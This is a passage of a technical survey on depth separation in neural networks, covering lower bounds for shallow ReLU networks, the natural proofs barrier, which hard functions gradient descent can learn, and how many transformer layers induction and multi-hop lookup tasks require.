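| *Every Layer Counts*, exact | Distorted pyramid | 4 and 3 | d⁴ | 2^(d−1)/d in the first layer | Every point of the hypercube | Any |

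## The conditions under which the lower bounds hold

Every exponential lower bound on shallow networks depends on conditions, such as a very steep target, an unusual input distribution, or a requirement that the network match the target exactly. These conditions determine how relevant a theorem is to networks that anyone would want to build. For well-behaved targets, mathematicians have proved an exponential gap only between depths 2 and 3, and there are good reasons why they have not got further.

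### Steepness, radius and accuracy

A sawtooth with ten folds has a slope of 1,024 on the interval from 0 to 1. Dividing the output by 1,024 reduces the slope to 1, but it also makes the sawtooth less than 0.001 high, so a constant comes within 0.0005 of it everywhere. Stretching the input by the same factor also reduces the slope to 1 and keeps the full height, but the sawtooth then runs over an interval 1,024 long. Either way, rescaling the weights in one layer turns a network for the old function into a network for the new one, so the number of units needed at each depth doesn't change.

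Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved the general rule in 2019. Suppose a target function has Lipschitz constant L, the inputs lie within a distance R of the origin, and every network of a certain depth and size has an approximation error of at least ε. Dividing the output by L reduces the Lipschitz constant to 1 and the lower bound on the error to ε/L². Stretching the input by a factor of L also reduces the Lipschitz constant to 1 and leaves ε unchanged, but it increases the radius to RL. A lower bound for a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can therefore be a rescaled lower bound for a steeper function.

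Rescaling does not change the ratio RL/g, where g is the typical gap that the theorem guarantees (the square root of the approximation error). For exact computation, *Every Layer Counts* uses the range of the target's output in place of g. The table gives this ratio for the main theorems, omitting constant factors in every row but the last. For heavy-tailed distributions, R is the radius that contains most of the probability.

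| Result | Depths | RL/g |
|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth with k folds | Growing and fixed | 2^k |
| *Every Layer Counts*, approximation | k + 1 and k | 2 to a power of order d³ |
| Eldan and Shamir | 3 and 2 | d⁵ |
| Daniely | 3 and 2 | d³ |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant | 3 and 2 | Constant |
| *Every Layer Counts*, exact | 4 and 3 | At most 2d |

Both approximation theorems that rule out more than one hidden layer have an exponential ratio. For 20 inputs, d³ is 8,000, so if the constant in the exponent is 1, the ratio for the 2026 hierarchy has more than 2,400 digits. With the inputs shrunk into the unit ball, the target would take very different values at points that agree in their first several thousand binary digits, while standard computer arithmetic keeps 53. It is hard to think of a practical task with such a target.

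### Uniform inputs are easy

Depth 2 is enough for any target that is not too steep when inputs are spread evenly over a cube, at least when the required accuracy is fixed. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the cube where every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. If L/g stays constant as the number of inputs d grows, a depth-2 network of width polynomial in d can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant L to within a typical gap of g. The first-layer weights can even be random, so only the output weights need to be chosen.

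The proof uses the same waves as Eldan and Shamir's lower bound, but to the opposite effect.

1. Write the target as a sum of waves. A high-frequency wave is steep unless it is small, so a limit on the target's slope is also a limit on its high frequencies. For a periodic target, the waves beyond frequency k contribute at most L²/(π²k²) to the average squared value. A reflection makes other targets periodic.
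2. Drop all waves above a cutoff proportional to L/g. The number that remain is the number of points with whole-number coordinates in a d-dimensional ball of that radius, which is polynomial in d if the radius is fixed.
3. Each remaining wave varies in only one direction, as a ReLU unit does, so it is an average of infinitely many weighted ReLU units. A large enough random sample of units comes close to this average.

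The calculation in step 1 also shows that a constant output equal to the target's average has a typical gap of at most 2L/π, or about 0.64L. The target could vary by as much as 2L√d, because the cube's opposite corners are 2√d apart, but it stays close to its average over most of the volume.

The guaranteed width is also very large, even when it is polynomial in d. When d is well above (L/g)², the width is about (dg²/L² + 2)^(L²/g²), up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor is 1 and there are 1,000 inputs, the width is about 4 billion units for a gap of L/2, which is barely better than a constant output. It rises to about 10^29 for a gap of L/4 and 10^108 for a gap of L/10. When (L/g)² exceeds d, the guaranteed width is exponential in d.

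Safran, Eldan and Shamir's polynomial width bound for radial targets has the same weakness, because the exponent of d grows like 1/ε⁹, where ε is here the largest error allowed on the unit ball. If the number of inputs, d, is fixed, the width is polynomial in 1/ε. They also proved that no width polynomial in both d and 1/ε is enough for every radial target with slope at most 1. One counterexample is the cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖) when the inputs follow a suitable heavy-tailed distribution.

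A trained network may need far fewer units than these figures suggest. Hsu and colleagues prove a lower bound that nearly matches their width, but it covers only networks with a random first layer. One of the functions they show is hard for such networks is a sine wave in the sum of some of the inputs. For 100 inputs and a gap of L/100, the wave depends on 31 of the inputs, and a random first layer with fewer than about 10^25 units fails at least half the time. A network whose first-layer weights can be set freely can approximate the wave with fewer than 70 units, because the wave varies in only one direction and all the units can point that way, with a crease at each peak and trough.

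The positive result is consistent with the unit-ball theorem of Safran, Reichman and Valiant, where the slope and the error are also constant but a depth-2 network needs exponential size, because the theorem uses a different distribution. Its inputs lie in tiny cubes around the pairs of bit strings. For strings of 20 bits there are about a trillion pairs, but an input drawn uniformly from the whole ball would still almost never land in one of these cubes. A network could therefore be wrong in all of them and still have a tiny average error over the ball. Safran and colleagues take the positive result as a strong sign that lower bounds like theirs are possible only for distributions far from uniform.

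The effect of capping depth at 2 depends on how the data are distributed as well as on the target function. Photographs and text are not uniformly distributed on a cube. Text consists of discrete symbols, so its inputs are separate points, but this doesn't imply that any useful function of text behaves like the parity of matching bits.

### Why stronger theorems are missing

The obvious next step is to prove an exponential gap for well-behaved targets at greater depths. This is hard because such a proof would also solve problems about threshold circuits that complexity theorists have failed to solve for decades.

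A small construction in Krishnan and Mossel's paper connects ReLU networks to threshold circuits. Suppose a threshold gate with whole-number weights outputs 1 if its weighted sum z is at least 0, and 0 if z is −1 or less. Then ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) gives the same output. Two ReLU units can therefore replace any such gate, and a ReLU network can copy a threshold circuit with at most twice the depth. A proof that a yes-or-no function is too hard for ReLU networks of some depth and polynomial size would therefore also prove that it is too hard for threshold circuits of about half that depth.

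The connection is harder to prove for targets with real-valued inputs and outputs. Vardi and Shamir proved it under mild conditions: nearly all input vectors lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, the target's values are bounded, and no coordinate of an input is nearly determined by the others.

1. Take a deep network of some fixed depth that approximates the target. Vardi and Shamir rebuild it with small weights, at the cost of roughly tripling its depth, so that most of its layers form a threshold circuit working on the rounded inputs.
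2. Suppose that threshold circuits of depth k − 2 and polynomial size could do everything that deeper ones can. One could then replace this circuit with a shallow one.
3. Together with the layers that convert numbers to bits and back, this would give a ReLU network of depth k that approximates the target.
4. So if no such network exists, some threshold circuits really do need more than k − 2 layers.

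The table shows what a gap between depth k and some larger fixed depth would imply if the target and the inputs meet these conditions.

| Depth k of the shallow network | Status or consequence |
|---|---|
| 2 | Proved by Eldan and Shamir, with no limit on the shallow network's weights |
| 3 | Open, with no known consequence for circuits |
| 4 | Would show that depth 2 is not enough for threshold circuits, even with weights of any size |
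| 5 | Would show that depth 3 is not enough for threshold circuits |
| 6 or more | Would show the same for depth k − 2, where the natural proofs barrier applies |

The natural proofs barrier, described by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich, explains why results like those in the last row are so hard to prove. To show that small circuits cannot compute some function, one usually looks for a property that the function has and no function with a small circuit has. The property is normally some form of complexity, so a good share of random functions have it too, and one can check for it fairly quickly given a full table of the function's values. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural. Any natural proof provides an efficient test that separates random functions from functions with small circuits. But cryptographers have designed functions that have small circuits and that, they believe,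 no efficient test can tell apart from random ones. If they are right, natural proofs cannot work against any class of circuits powerful enough to compute these functions, such as threshold circuits of depth 4.

If these functions are as secure as cryptographers believe, a low cap on depth does not ensure legibility, because even a four-layer circuit can compute something that nobody could work out from its inputs and outputs alone.

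Vardi, Reichman and colleagues extended the barrier in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021). They call a function benign if its slope is at most polynomial in d and a computer can evaluate it in exponential time, which is a very weak requirement. A proof that polynomial-size depth-4 networks cannot approximate some benign function would also prove that polynomial-size depth-2 threshold circuits cannot solve every problem solvable in exponential time. The barrier applies even if no deeper network is known to compute the function, so letting the deep network's depth grow with d does not avoid it.

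The missing theorems are not evidence that shallow networks are good enough. Complexity theorists have not ruled out that two layers of threshold gates could solve every problem that takes exponential time, though it would be astonishing if they could. Vardi and colleagues prove by a counting argument that hard functions exist. There are so many functions with slope at most 1 that some cannot be approximated by any network of polynomial size whose weights have polynomially many bits, whatever its depth. (The accuracy required there increases with d, so this is consistent with the result for uniform inputs.) But counting doesn't identify any of these functions, and a function that is hard at every depth doesn't show what an extra layer adds.

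The 2026 theorems avoid the barrier but do not remove it. All the inputs in the *Every Layer Counts* hierarchy lie at exponential distances from the origin, which violates the first of Vardi and Shamir's conditions. In August 2026, Safran still described the circuit problems as open. He suggested that separating depth 4 from depth 3 is the most promising case to try next, because proving a well-behaved gap there is not known to settle any of those problems. Such a proof would need a new kind of target function, since Vardi and Shamir showed that polynomial-size networks gain nothing from fixed depths above 3 when the target depends on a single input or only on the distance from the origin.

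No theorem yet establishes whether capping a network at ten layers makes it exponentially larger for some well-behaved function.

### Exact computation

Lower bounds are easier to prove when a network must match its target exactly, but the target can become much easier to compute once a small error is allowed. Krishnan and Mossel's function is an extreme case. It takes n bits, assigns a prime number to each, and outputs the square root of the product of the primes whose bits are 1. With three bits and the primes 2, 3 and 5, the possible outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. None of these is a sum of rational multiples of the others, and the same is true for any number of bits.

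The function is hard because its 2^n outputs are independent. When the inputs are bits, a ReLU network's output is a sum with one term for each path whose units are all switched on, and each term is the product of the weights along that path. A network of depth d and width w has on the order of w^d paths, so every output is a sum of numbers from a fixed list of that length. Such a list can produce at most as many independent outputs as it has entries, so w^d must be at least on the order of 2^n.

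A shallow threshold circuit can still compute the first polynomially many digits of the product by adding the logarithms of the chosen factors and then taking the exponential. Only the later digits are hard for such a circuit to compute, and no computer would store them.

The other main test of exact computation is finding the maximum of n numbers. In the obvious method, each hidden layer compares the numbers in pairs and passes on the larger of each pair, using the identity max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t). This takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no network can compute the maximum with fewer, whatever its width. Later work supported the conjecture in special cases, including networks whose weights are all whole numbers.

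In *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) disproved the conjecture by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the conjecture required three. In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026) used computer searches to extend the result to ten numbers and later to twelve. In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, Wang and Basu (2026) independently found different networks for five to eight numbers.

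These searches combine many terms such as

max{max(a, b) + max(c, d), max(a, c) + max(b, e)}

The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima and the second computes the outer one. The aim is to find positive and negative coefficients that make all the unwanted creases cancel, leaving only the maximum. Because the maximum doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, it is enough to check inputs sorted from largest to smallest, where the maximum is the first number. This turns the search for coefficients into a system of linear equations. For eight numbers, Wang and Basu's system had 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns.

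*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich et al., October 2026) proves that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of n numbers exactly, for every n. The result extends to all ReLU networks because any continuous piecewise-linear function can be written as a sum and difference of maxima of linear functions. If width is unlimited, a network capped at depth 3 (two hidden layers) can therefore reproduce any deeper ReLU network exactly.

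The known constructions are enormous, however. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a formula for the widths of a simplified version. For ten numbers, the two hidden layers have 56 and about 1.25 trillion units. A tournament computes the same function with 31 units in four hidden layers, and it is easy to follow. Zimmermann adds that computing the two-layer network's weights is intractable when there are many inputs.

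Some of this width is probably avoidable. For the maximum of six numbers, the formula gives hidden layers of 22 and 315,872 units, but *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) describes a network with hidden layers of only 17 and 41. Nobody has proved that the maximum needs exponential width at depth 3, but some other functions do need it. One is Safran's distorted pyramid, which a depth-4 network can compute at polynomial width. Brunck and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a depth-3 network can compute it too, but by Safran's lower bound that network's first hidden layer needs more than 11 trillion units when there are 50 inputs.

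## Which of the hard functions training can find

Limiting depth removes a capability only if the deeper network would have learned it in training. Training almost certainly fails on many of the hard functions, because they provide no initial signal to learn from. But theorists have found functions that a deep network provably learns and that shallow networks, under some conditions, approximate badly.

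### Fractals that deep networks can represent but not learn

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, used fractals to study whether training can exploit depth. One example is the Cantor set, which can be approximated by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds, 2^n intervals remain. The network has to decide whether a point lies in one of these intervals or in a gap, and half of the examples are of each kind.

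A deep network can do this by folding, as it does with the sawtooth. A depth of 2n + 1 and a width of 10 are enough for n rounds, so ten rounds need at most 21 layers, while a network with a single hidden layer needs more than 1,000 units.

Whether training finds such a network depends on which rounds the gap examples come from. Suppose they come equally from five rounds, which is a coarse distribution. A network that represents only the largest gap classifies 60% of all examples correctly, one that also represents the gaps from round two classifies 70% correctly, and so on up to 100%. In the finest distribution, every gap example comes from the last round, so a network that represents the gaps from all the earlier rounds but not the last classifies only half of all examples correctly.

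Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that, for the finest distribution, the gradient is usually zero at the start. With 40 rounds and a network of depth 100 and width 10, which is more than deep enough to represent the fractal, the gradient at a random start is zero with a probability of at least 99%.

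1. After 39 rounds, the remaining intervals have a total length of (2/3)^39, about one part in seven million. The creases of a random network almost certainly miss all of them, so the network's output is a straight line on each interval.
2. In the last round, the gap examples fill the middle third of each interval and the other examples fill the two outer thirds. Both groups have the same average position, so a straight line has the same average over both.
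3. A small change in any weight also changes the output along a straight line. Whatever it gains on one group it loses on the other, so no change reduces the error.

The theorem assumes small random starting weights. Training on a finite sample adds noise to the gradient, so in practice the weights move, but the error is so flat almost everywhere that they are very unlikely to reach a better solution. For Cantor distributions in general, if shallower networks have an error rate exponentially close to one half, the deep network's gradient is exponentially close to zero. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that this holds for all distributions.

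They also trained networks on a two-dimensional version with five rounds and 50,000 examples. On the coarse distribution, deeper networks used their parameters more efficiently, and a wide enough network of depth 5 made almost no errors. But the accuracy of the best depth-5 network fell drastically as the gap examples moved to later rounds. On another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the same shift did not affect the accuracy of wide networks. That task may have been too easy, since five rounds produce only 243 pieces, compared with 1,024 in the Cantor version.

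### What a weak approximation permits

Two years later, Eran Malach, Gilad Yehudai, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir proved more generally that gradient descent can teach a deep network a function only if a shallow network can approximate that function at least weakly. A weak approximation only has to beat the best constant guess by a margin that shrinks no faster than 1/d^k for some fixed k, where d is the number of inputs. For yes-or-no answers and 100 inputs, a margin of 1/d² means being right 50.01% of the time. A margin like 2^(−d) is too small.

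This follows from the formula for the gradient. Let N be the network's output and y the target, and let the error be the average of ½(N − y)². The derivative of the error with respect to a weight w is the average of (N − y)·∂N/∂w. The target affects this derivative only through the average of y·∂N/∂w, which is the correlation between the target and the network's response to a small change in w. With random weights, that response is typically a simple function. In the Cantor example, even a 100-layer network responds like a straight line on each interval. If the target has no noticeable correlation with simple functions, the gradient contains almost no information about the target.

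Parity shows how weak the signal can get. Each of the d inputs is +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the inputs in a secret subset. The product is 1 if the subset contains an even number of −1s, and −1 otherwise. There are 2^d possible subsets, and for uniformly random inputs the products for any two of them are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of any function with all 2^d targets therefore add up to its average square. If ∂N/∂w has an average square of 1, its squared correlation with a parity is only 2^(−d) on average over the 2^d parities.

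For 50 inputs, a typical correlation is 2^(−25), or about 3 in 100 million, and detecting one that small takes on the order of 2^50 examples. So the gradient is practically the same for nearly every secret subset, whatever the network's depth. Yet slightly more than 50 examples are usually enough to identify the subset by solving a system of linear equations.

Parity is hard to learn even though a depth-2 network can compute it. The product of the chosen inputs depends only on how many of them are −1, and at most d ReLU units can compute the required zigzag function of that count. Weak approximation by a shallow network is therefore necessary but not sufficient for learning. Malach, Yehudai and their co-authors found a necessary and sufficient condition for algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, each known up to a small error. Such an algorithm can learn a class of functions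 efficiently exactly when one fixed collection of features weakly approximates every function in the class. Parities don't meet this condition, because each feature correlates noticeably with only a few of the 2^d parities.

Researchers have concluded that several functions with proven depth separations cannot be learned efficiently, even by networks deep enough to represent them. The parity of matching bits, the target in one of the best-behaved separations, is probably one of these functions, since its correlation with any single unit is exponentially small. For such functions, a cap on depth rules out no solution that training could have found.

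### A function that a deep network learns in stages

For years, nearly all proofs that depth helps learning concerned a single extra layer. Safran and Lee (2021) showed in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* that gradient descent can train a network with two layers of sigmoidal units to tell whether a point lies inside a ball, and that a network with one such layer cannot do as well. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) studied in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* how a three-layer network learns a composition of two simpler functions.

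In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, compared networks of any fixed depth with networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Their main example is the deep quadratic function. For eight inputs, each +1 or −1, it is

f(x) = (1/√3)·[½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈]

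Each product of four inputs is a product of two pairs, and the product of all eight inputs is a product of two groups of four. A product of d inputs has log₂ d levels, so a product of 1,024 inputs has ten. The learner starts without information about which inputs form pairs or which pairs form groups of four.

| Level | Products | Weight of each in f | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 pairs | 0.289 | 1/3 |
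| 2 | 2 fours | 0.408 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 product of all eight | 0.577 | 1/3 |

The products are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly random, so each one adds the square of its weight to the variance. With these weights, every level contributes equally to the variance.

Ren and colleagues train the network one layer at a time:

1. Layer 1 forms all 28 products of two inputs, and training adjusts their weights one by one. Each weight settles near the product's correlation with the target, which is 0.289 for the four pairs in f and zero for the other 24. The procedure sets small weights to exactly zero, so only the four correct pairs survive.
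2. Layer 2 multiplies the surviving pairs with each other, which gives six products of four inputs. Two of these have a correlation of 0.408 with the target and survive.
3. Layer 3 multiplies those two and obtains the product of all eight inputs, with a correlation of 0.577.

(Later layers also try combinations with the original inputs and rebuild the products found earlier, but this adds no new products here.)

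With 1,024 inputs, a learner has about two million candidates to test at each layer, while there are 2^1024 possible products. A product of 512 inputs has 16 times the weight of a pair in f, so it would be easy to recognise, but the learner could hardly find it without the lower levels. If f contained only its products of 512 inputs, the learner would face something like the parity problem with a secret subset.

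The theorem requires a number of examples that is polynomial in d but enormous, about 10^36 for 1,024 inputs if the constant is 1. Far fewer are probably needed, because about a million examples should be enough to detect a correlation of 0.014, the weight of a pair, among two million candidates.

### What a network of fixed depth misses

Ren and colleagues also prove that, if the number of inputs is large enough, every network of fixed depth and polynomial width has an approximation error of at least 1/16 on the deep quadratic function, provided its activations are smooth and its weights are small. Always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

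1. Over the range where a unit's input nearly always falls, a smooth activation is close to a polynomial. Replacing every activation with such a polynomial barely changes the network's output.
2. The whole network is now a polynomial, whose degree is the product of the degrees used in its layers. For a fixed number of layers, this degree stays far below √d.
3. On inputs of ±1, a polynomial of degree p is uncorrelated with every product of more than p different inputs. It therefore misses all the products of √d or more inputs, which account for at least a third of the variance of f.

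The proof gives an error close to 1/3. It fails for networks with log₂ d layers, because doubling the degree at each layer is enough to reach d.

The theorem places strict conditions on the network. The activations must have bounded first and second derivatives, among other requirements. Common smooth activations such as the sigmoid, tanh and GELU qualify, but the ReLU does not. No layer's weights may lengthen a vector by more than a factor of d^c, where d is the number of inputs and c is below 1/512 for one hidden layer and smaller for more. Standard random starting weights lengthen a vector by at most a constant factor, so they meet this condition when d is large enough. But if that constant is 2, d must be more than 2^512, so the theorem gives no bound for a network of any realistic size.

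The limit on the weights is essential. Ren and colleagues show that a single unit with a cosine activation can compute the product of any number of inputs if the weights are all π/2. For a product of √d inputs, those weights already exceed the limit. ReLU units can also compute such products, using one unit per input. Each level of f then takes d units, so a depth-2 ReLU network can compute f exactly with d·log₂ d units, which is 24 for 8 inputs and 10,240 for 1,024.

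A small shallow ReLU network can represent the deep quadratic function if there is no limit on its weights, so in that setting the function does not separate deep networks from shallow ones. To find that shallow network, training would have to discover which 512 inputs belong together without first finding the pairs, the groups of four and so on. That seems very unlikely, but the theorem does not rule it out.

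The result is consistent with the weak approximation requirement. Since x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1, a depth-2 network with modest weights can compute the lowest level of f. This reduces the error from 1 to 2/3 with 8 inputs and to 9/10 with 1,024. Explaining a tenth of the variance is a poor approximation, but it is far better than the 1/d² margin in the parity discussion, and it is enough for a deep network to start learning. In the finest Cantor distribution, by contrast, the early levels contribute nothing to accuracy, so training cannot make initial progress.

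Ordinary training may not learn the deep quadratic function, even though this procedure does. The procedure trains each layer separately on fresh examples, adjusts one weight at a time, and uses layers that multiply features directly. It also relies on uniformly random bits, which make different products exactly uncorrelated. In photographs or text, many features are correlated, so some wrong pairs would also pass the test. Ren, Wang and Lee leave open whether training all the layers together would also work.

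### Targets that make a depth cap costly

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, describes when learning in stages works. The final output must correlate with the lower-level parts of the target, so that the early layers can start learning before the later ones have learned anything. An early layer must be able to fit this signal without absorbing errors that belong to higher levels, and in fitting it must produce features that the next layer can use. These conditions are sufficient, but the paper does not say that they are necessary.

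The same paper proves that a deep network can learn a simple model of language in this way. The model starts from a label, replaces it with a string of s symbols according to one of m rules, then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and so on for L levels. The network has to recover the label from the final string. With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 5, that string has 32 symbols. A convolutional network with L layers, trained one layer at a time, needs a number of examples that grows roughly like m^L, which is 1,024 here. The researchers who introduced the model conjectured that a shallow network needs a number that grows like m^(s^L), or about 2 × 10^19 here, but nobody has proved this.

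Training data can also supply a signal that the final answer lacks by including intermediate results, as written chains of thought do. Each stage of the computation then has its own target. For example, a learner that is given the running product after each input of a parity problem only has to learn one multiplication at a time.

A depth cap is therefore most likely to hurt performance when the target has many levels, each built from the one below, and each level leaves a detectable trace in the data. If a shallow network does no better than guessing, a deeper one trained on the same examples would probably fail too, so the cap makes little difference. If the shallow network does somewhat better than guessing, a deeper one may be able to learn much more, so partial success at low depth is not evidence that the cap does little harm.

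## Depth in transformers and tasks with many steps

Many questions about a text take several steps to answer because the reader has to look up one fact to know which fact to look up next. Theorists have turned this kind of task into precise problems and worked out how many blocks a transformer needs to solve them. Their papers call a block a layer.

### Finding a token and copying what followed

In the induction task, a transformer has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that came after it. For example, the answer is "Lovelace" if the text so far is "Ada Lovelace was born in London. Ada". Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and their colleagues found that language models commonly contain attention heads that do this, and called them induction heads.

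An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. Two layers with one head each can solve the induction task:

1. In the first layer, every token copies the identity of the token before it. The vector for "Lovelace" now records that "Ada" came just before.
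2. In the second layer, the final "Ada" looks for the latest position that has "Ada" recorded as its predecessor, and copies the token there.

Small trained models use this mechanism too. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports on a two-layer model trained to 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output, while leaving the second layer's heads intact, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

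A single layer can solve the task only if it is very large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove this with a game for two players. Alice has a string of k bits and Bob has the number of one position in it. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so the message has to contain at least k bits. A small one-layer transformer would let them cheat:

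1. They write an input of 2k + 1 tokens together. Alice's bits take every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. The last token is also a question mark, so the correct output is the bit Bob wants.
2. The last token's query is always the same, so Alice can work out how much weight each of her bits receives without seeing Bob's tokens. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values and their total weight.
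3. Bob combines these numbers with those for his own tokens and reads off the answer.

The length of Alice's message is proportional to the number of heads times the vector dimension times the bits of precision. This product must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input length n. The argument does not work for two layers, because after the first layer the vectors at Alice's positions also depend on Bob's tokens.

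For two layers, a product of the order of log n is enough, so the one-layer transformer has to be exponentially larger. This gap is milder than the one for feedforward networks, where the shallow network needs a size exponential in the number of inputs, which nobody could build. The one-layer transformer only needs a size proportional to the length of the text, and the gap is exponential because the two-layer one is so small. A single layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers has a product of 65,536. If the constant in the theorem is 1, the theorem rules out induction by this layer only on inputs of more than about 131,000 tokens. A designer who stops at one layer because people can read such a model directly can still get induction, but needs a much larger model.

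### Several lookups in a row

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) extends the task to k lookups, called k hops. Each hop starts where the last one ended, finds the latest earlier occurrence of the token at that position, and moves to the position after that occurrence.

In the text d e c d b c a b a, the hops start from the final a in position 9. The last earlier a is in position 7, so the first hop leads to the b in position 8. The last b before that is in position 5, so the second hop leads to the c in position 6. The third hop leads to the d in position 4 and the fourth to the e in position 2, so the answer for four hops is e.

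Following four hops at one hop per layer would take four layers after the first, which again records the preceding tokens. The construction by Sanford and colleagues needs only three, because all positions compute their hops in parallel. In the first of these three layers, each position finds where one hop leads. In the second, it attends to the position it reached and copies that position's one-hop result, which gives the result of two hops. The third layer does the same with the two-hop results, which gives four.

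| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b | a |
| Layer 1: preceding token | – | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b |
| Layer 2: position after one hop | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | – | 6 | 8 |
| Layer 3: position after two hops | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Layer 4: position after four hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |

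In layer 4, position 9 stores the fact that two hops from it lead to position 6, and position 6 stores the fact that two hops from it lead to position 2. When the number of hops is not a power of two, the network also keeps a running result. Five hops, for example, are one hop plus four.

In general, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, with one head per layer and vectors whose dimension does not grow with the length of the text. A thousand hops therefore need at most 11 layers, and a million need at most 21. The sawtooth also gets its exponential growth from repeated composition, but each of its layers applies the same simple function once more, while each layer here composes the function computed so far with itself.

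The evidence that fewer layers are not enough depends on a conjecture about parallel computing. Suppose many machines with small memories each hold a piece of a graph, which is either one ring of n nodes or two separate rings of n/2 nodes each. The machines exchange messages in rounds. The cycle conjecture is that they need a number of rounds proportional to log n to determine which graph they have.

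Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. They also write the graph as a text in which every two hops move one step around a ring. With k nodes in total, k hops make k/2 steps and return to the starting node only if there are two rings. A transformer that made k hops in far fewer than log k layers would therefore refute the conjecture. This holds if k is at most about the square root of the text's length and the width times the number of heads stays well below k.

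The number of heads also limits what a single layer can do. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one layer of attention with k heads and no feedforward part cannot make k + 1 hops.

### Adding layers and adding width in training

Training can find these constructions for hops, at least in small models. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on 100-token texts made from four symbols, and each model had to handle every number of hops up to 16. The two-layer model learned only the single hop and had an error of at least 10% on anything longer. The three-layer model learned up to two hops, the four-layer model up to four, the five-layer model up to eight, and the six-layer model all 16. In theory, three, four and five layers could reach 3, 7 and 15 hops, so those trained models fell somewhat short of what their depth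 allows.

The attention patterns also resembled the construction. In the six-layer model, one head in the first layer attended to the preceding token, and heads in the later layers attended to positions one, one, two, three and eight hops back.

Doubling both the width, from 128 to 256, and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer but required far more parameters. Adding a third layer to the narrow two-layer model adds about 198,000 parameters, while doubling its width adds about 1.2 million. A wide five-layer model performed roughly as well as a narrow six-layer one but had 3.3 times as many parameters.

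Sanford and colleagues suggest that the number of layers times the logarithm of the width is what matters. The sawtooth has the same tradeoff, where halving the depth squares the width needed. They tested only two widths, which is weak evidence for such a rule, and the test favored wide models. Even the narrow models had more dimensions than the text had tokens, so they could hold much of the text in one vector instead of following the hops.

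Width helps much less when a model has to keep track of something that changes at every step. For example, a model might have to track five cups as someone rearranges them, giving the overall rearrangement after each move. This is a case of recognising a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading from left to right. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any regular language on inputs of n tokens. The network combines neighbouring moves in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A 32-layer model can therefore handle about 64 tokens, and an 80-layer model about 262,000.

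Some of the layers can be reused. A looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times, can perform the task by repeating eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applying nine more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can do everything that a transformer does if the transformer has fixed depth and width polynomial in n. Complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot track the cups over long sequences. If they are right, a transformer of fixed depth can only track the cups if its width grows faster than any polynomial in n.

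Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on 100 million sequences of rearrangements and measured the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95% accurate. With a width of 512, every additional five layers or so doubled this length. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven tokens to it.

| Layers | Width | Sequence length from the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
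| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 12 | 512 | 55 |
| 24 | 512 | 313 |

By the same curves, a six-layer model would need a width of about 11,500 to match the 12-layer model and about 700 trillion to match the 24-layer one. The second figure is an extreme extrapolation, since the largest width tested was 1,024, but it agrees with the theory that width is a very poor substitute for depth on this task.

### What width can do on graphs

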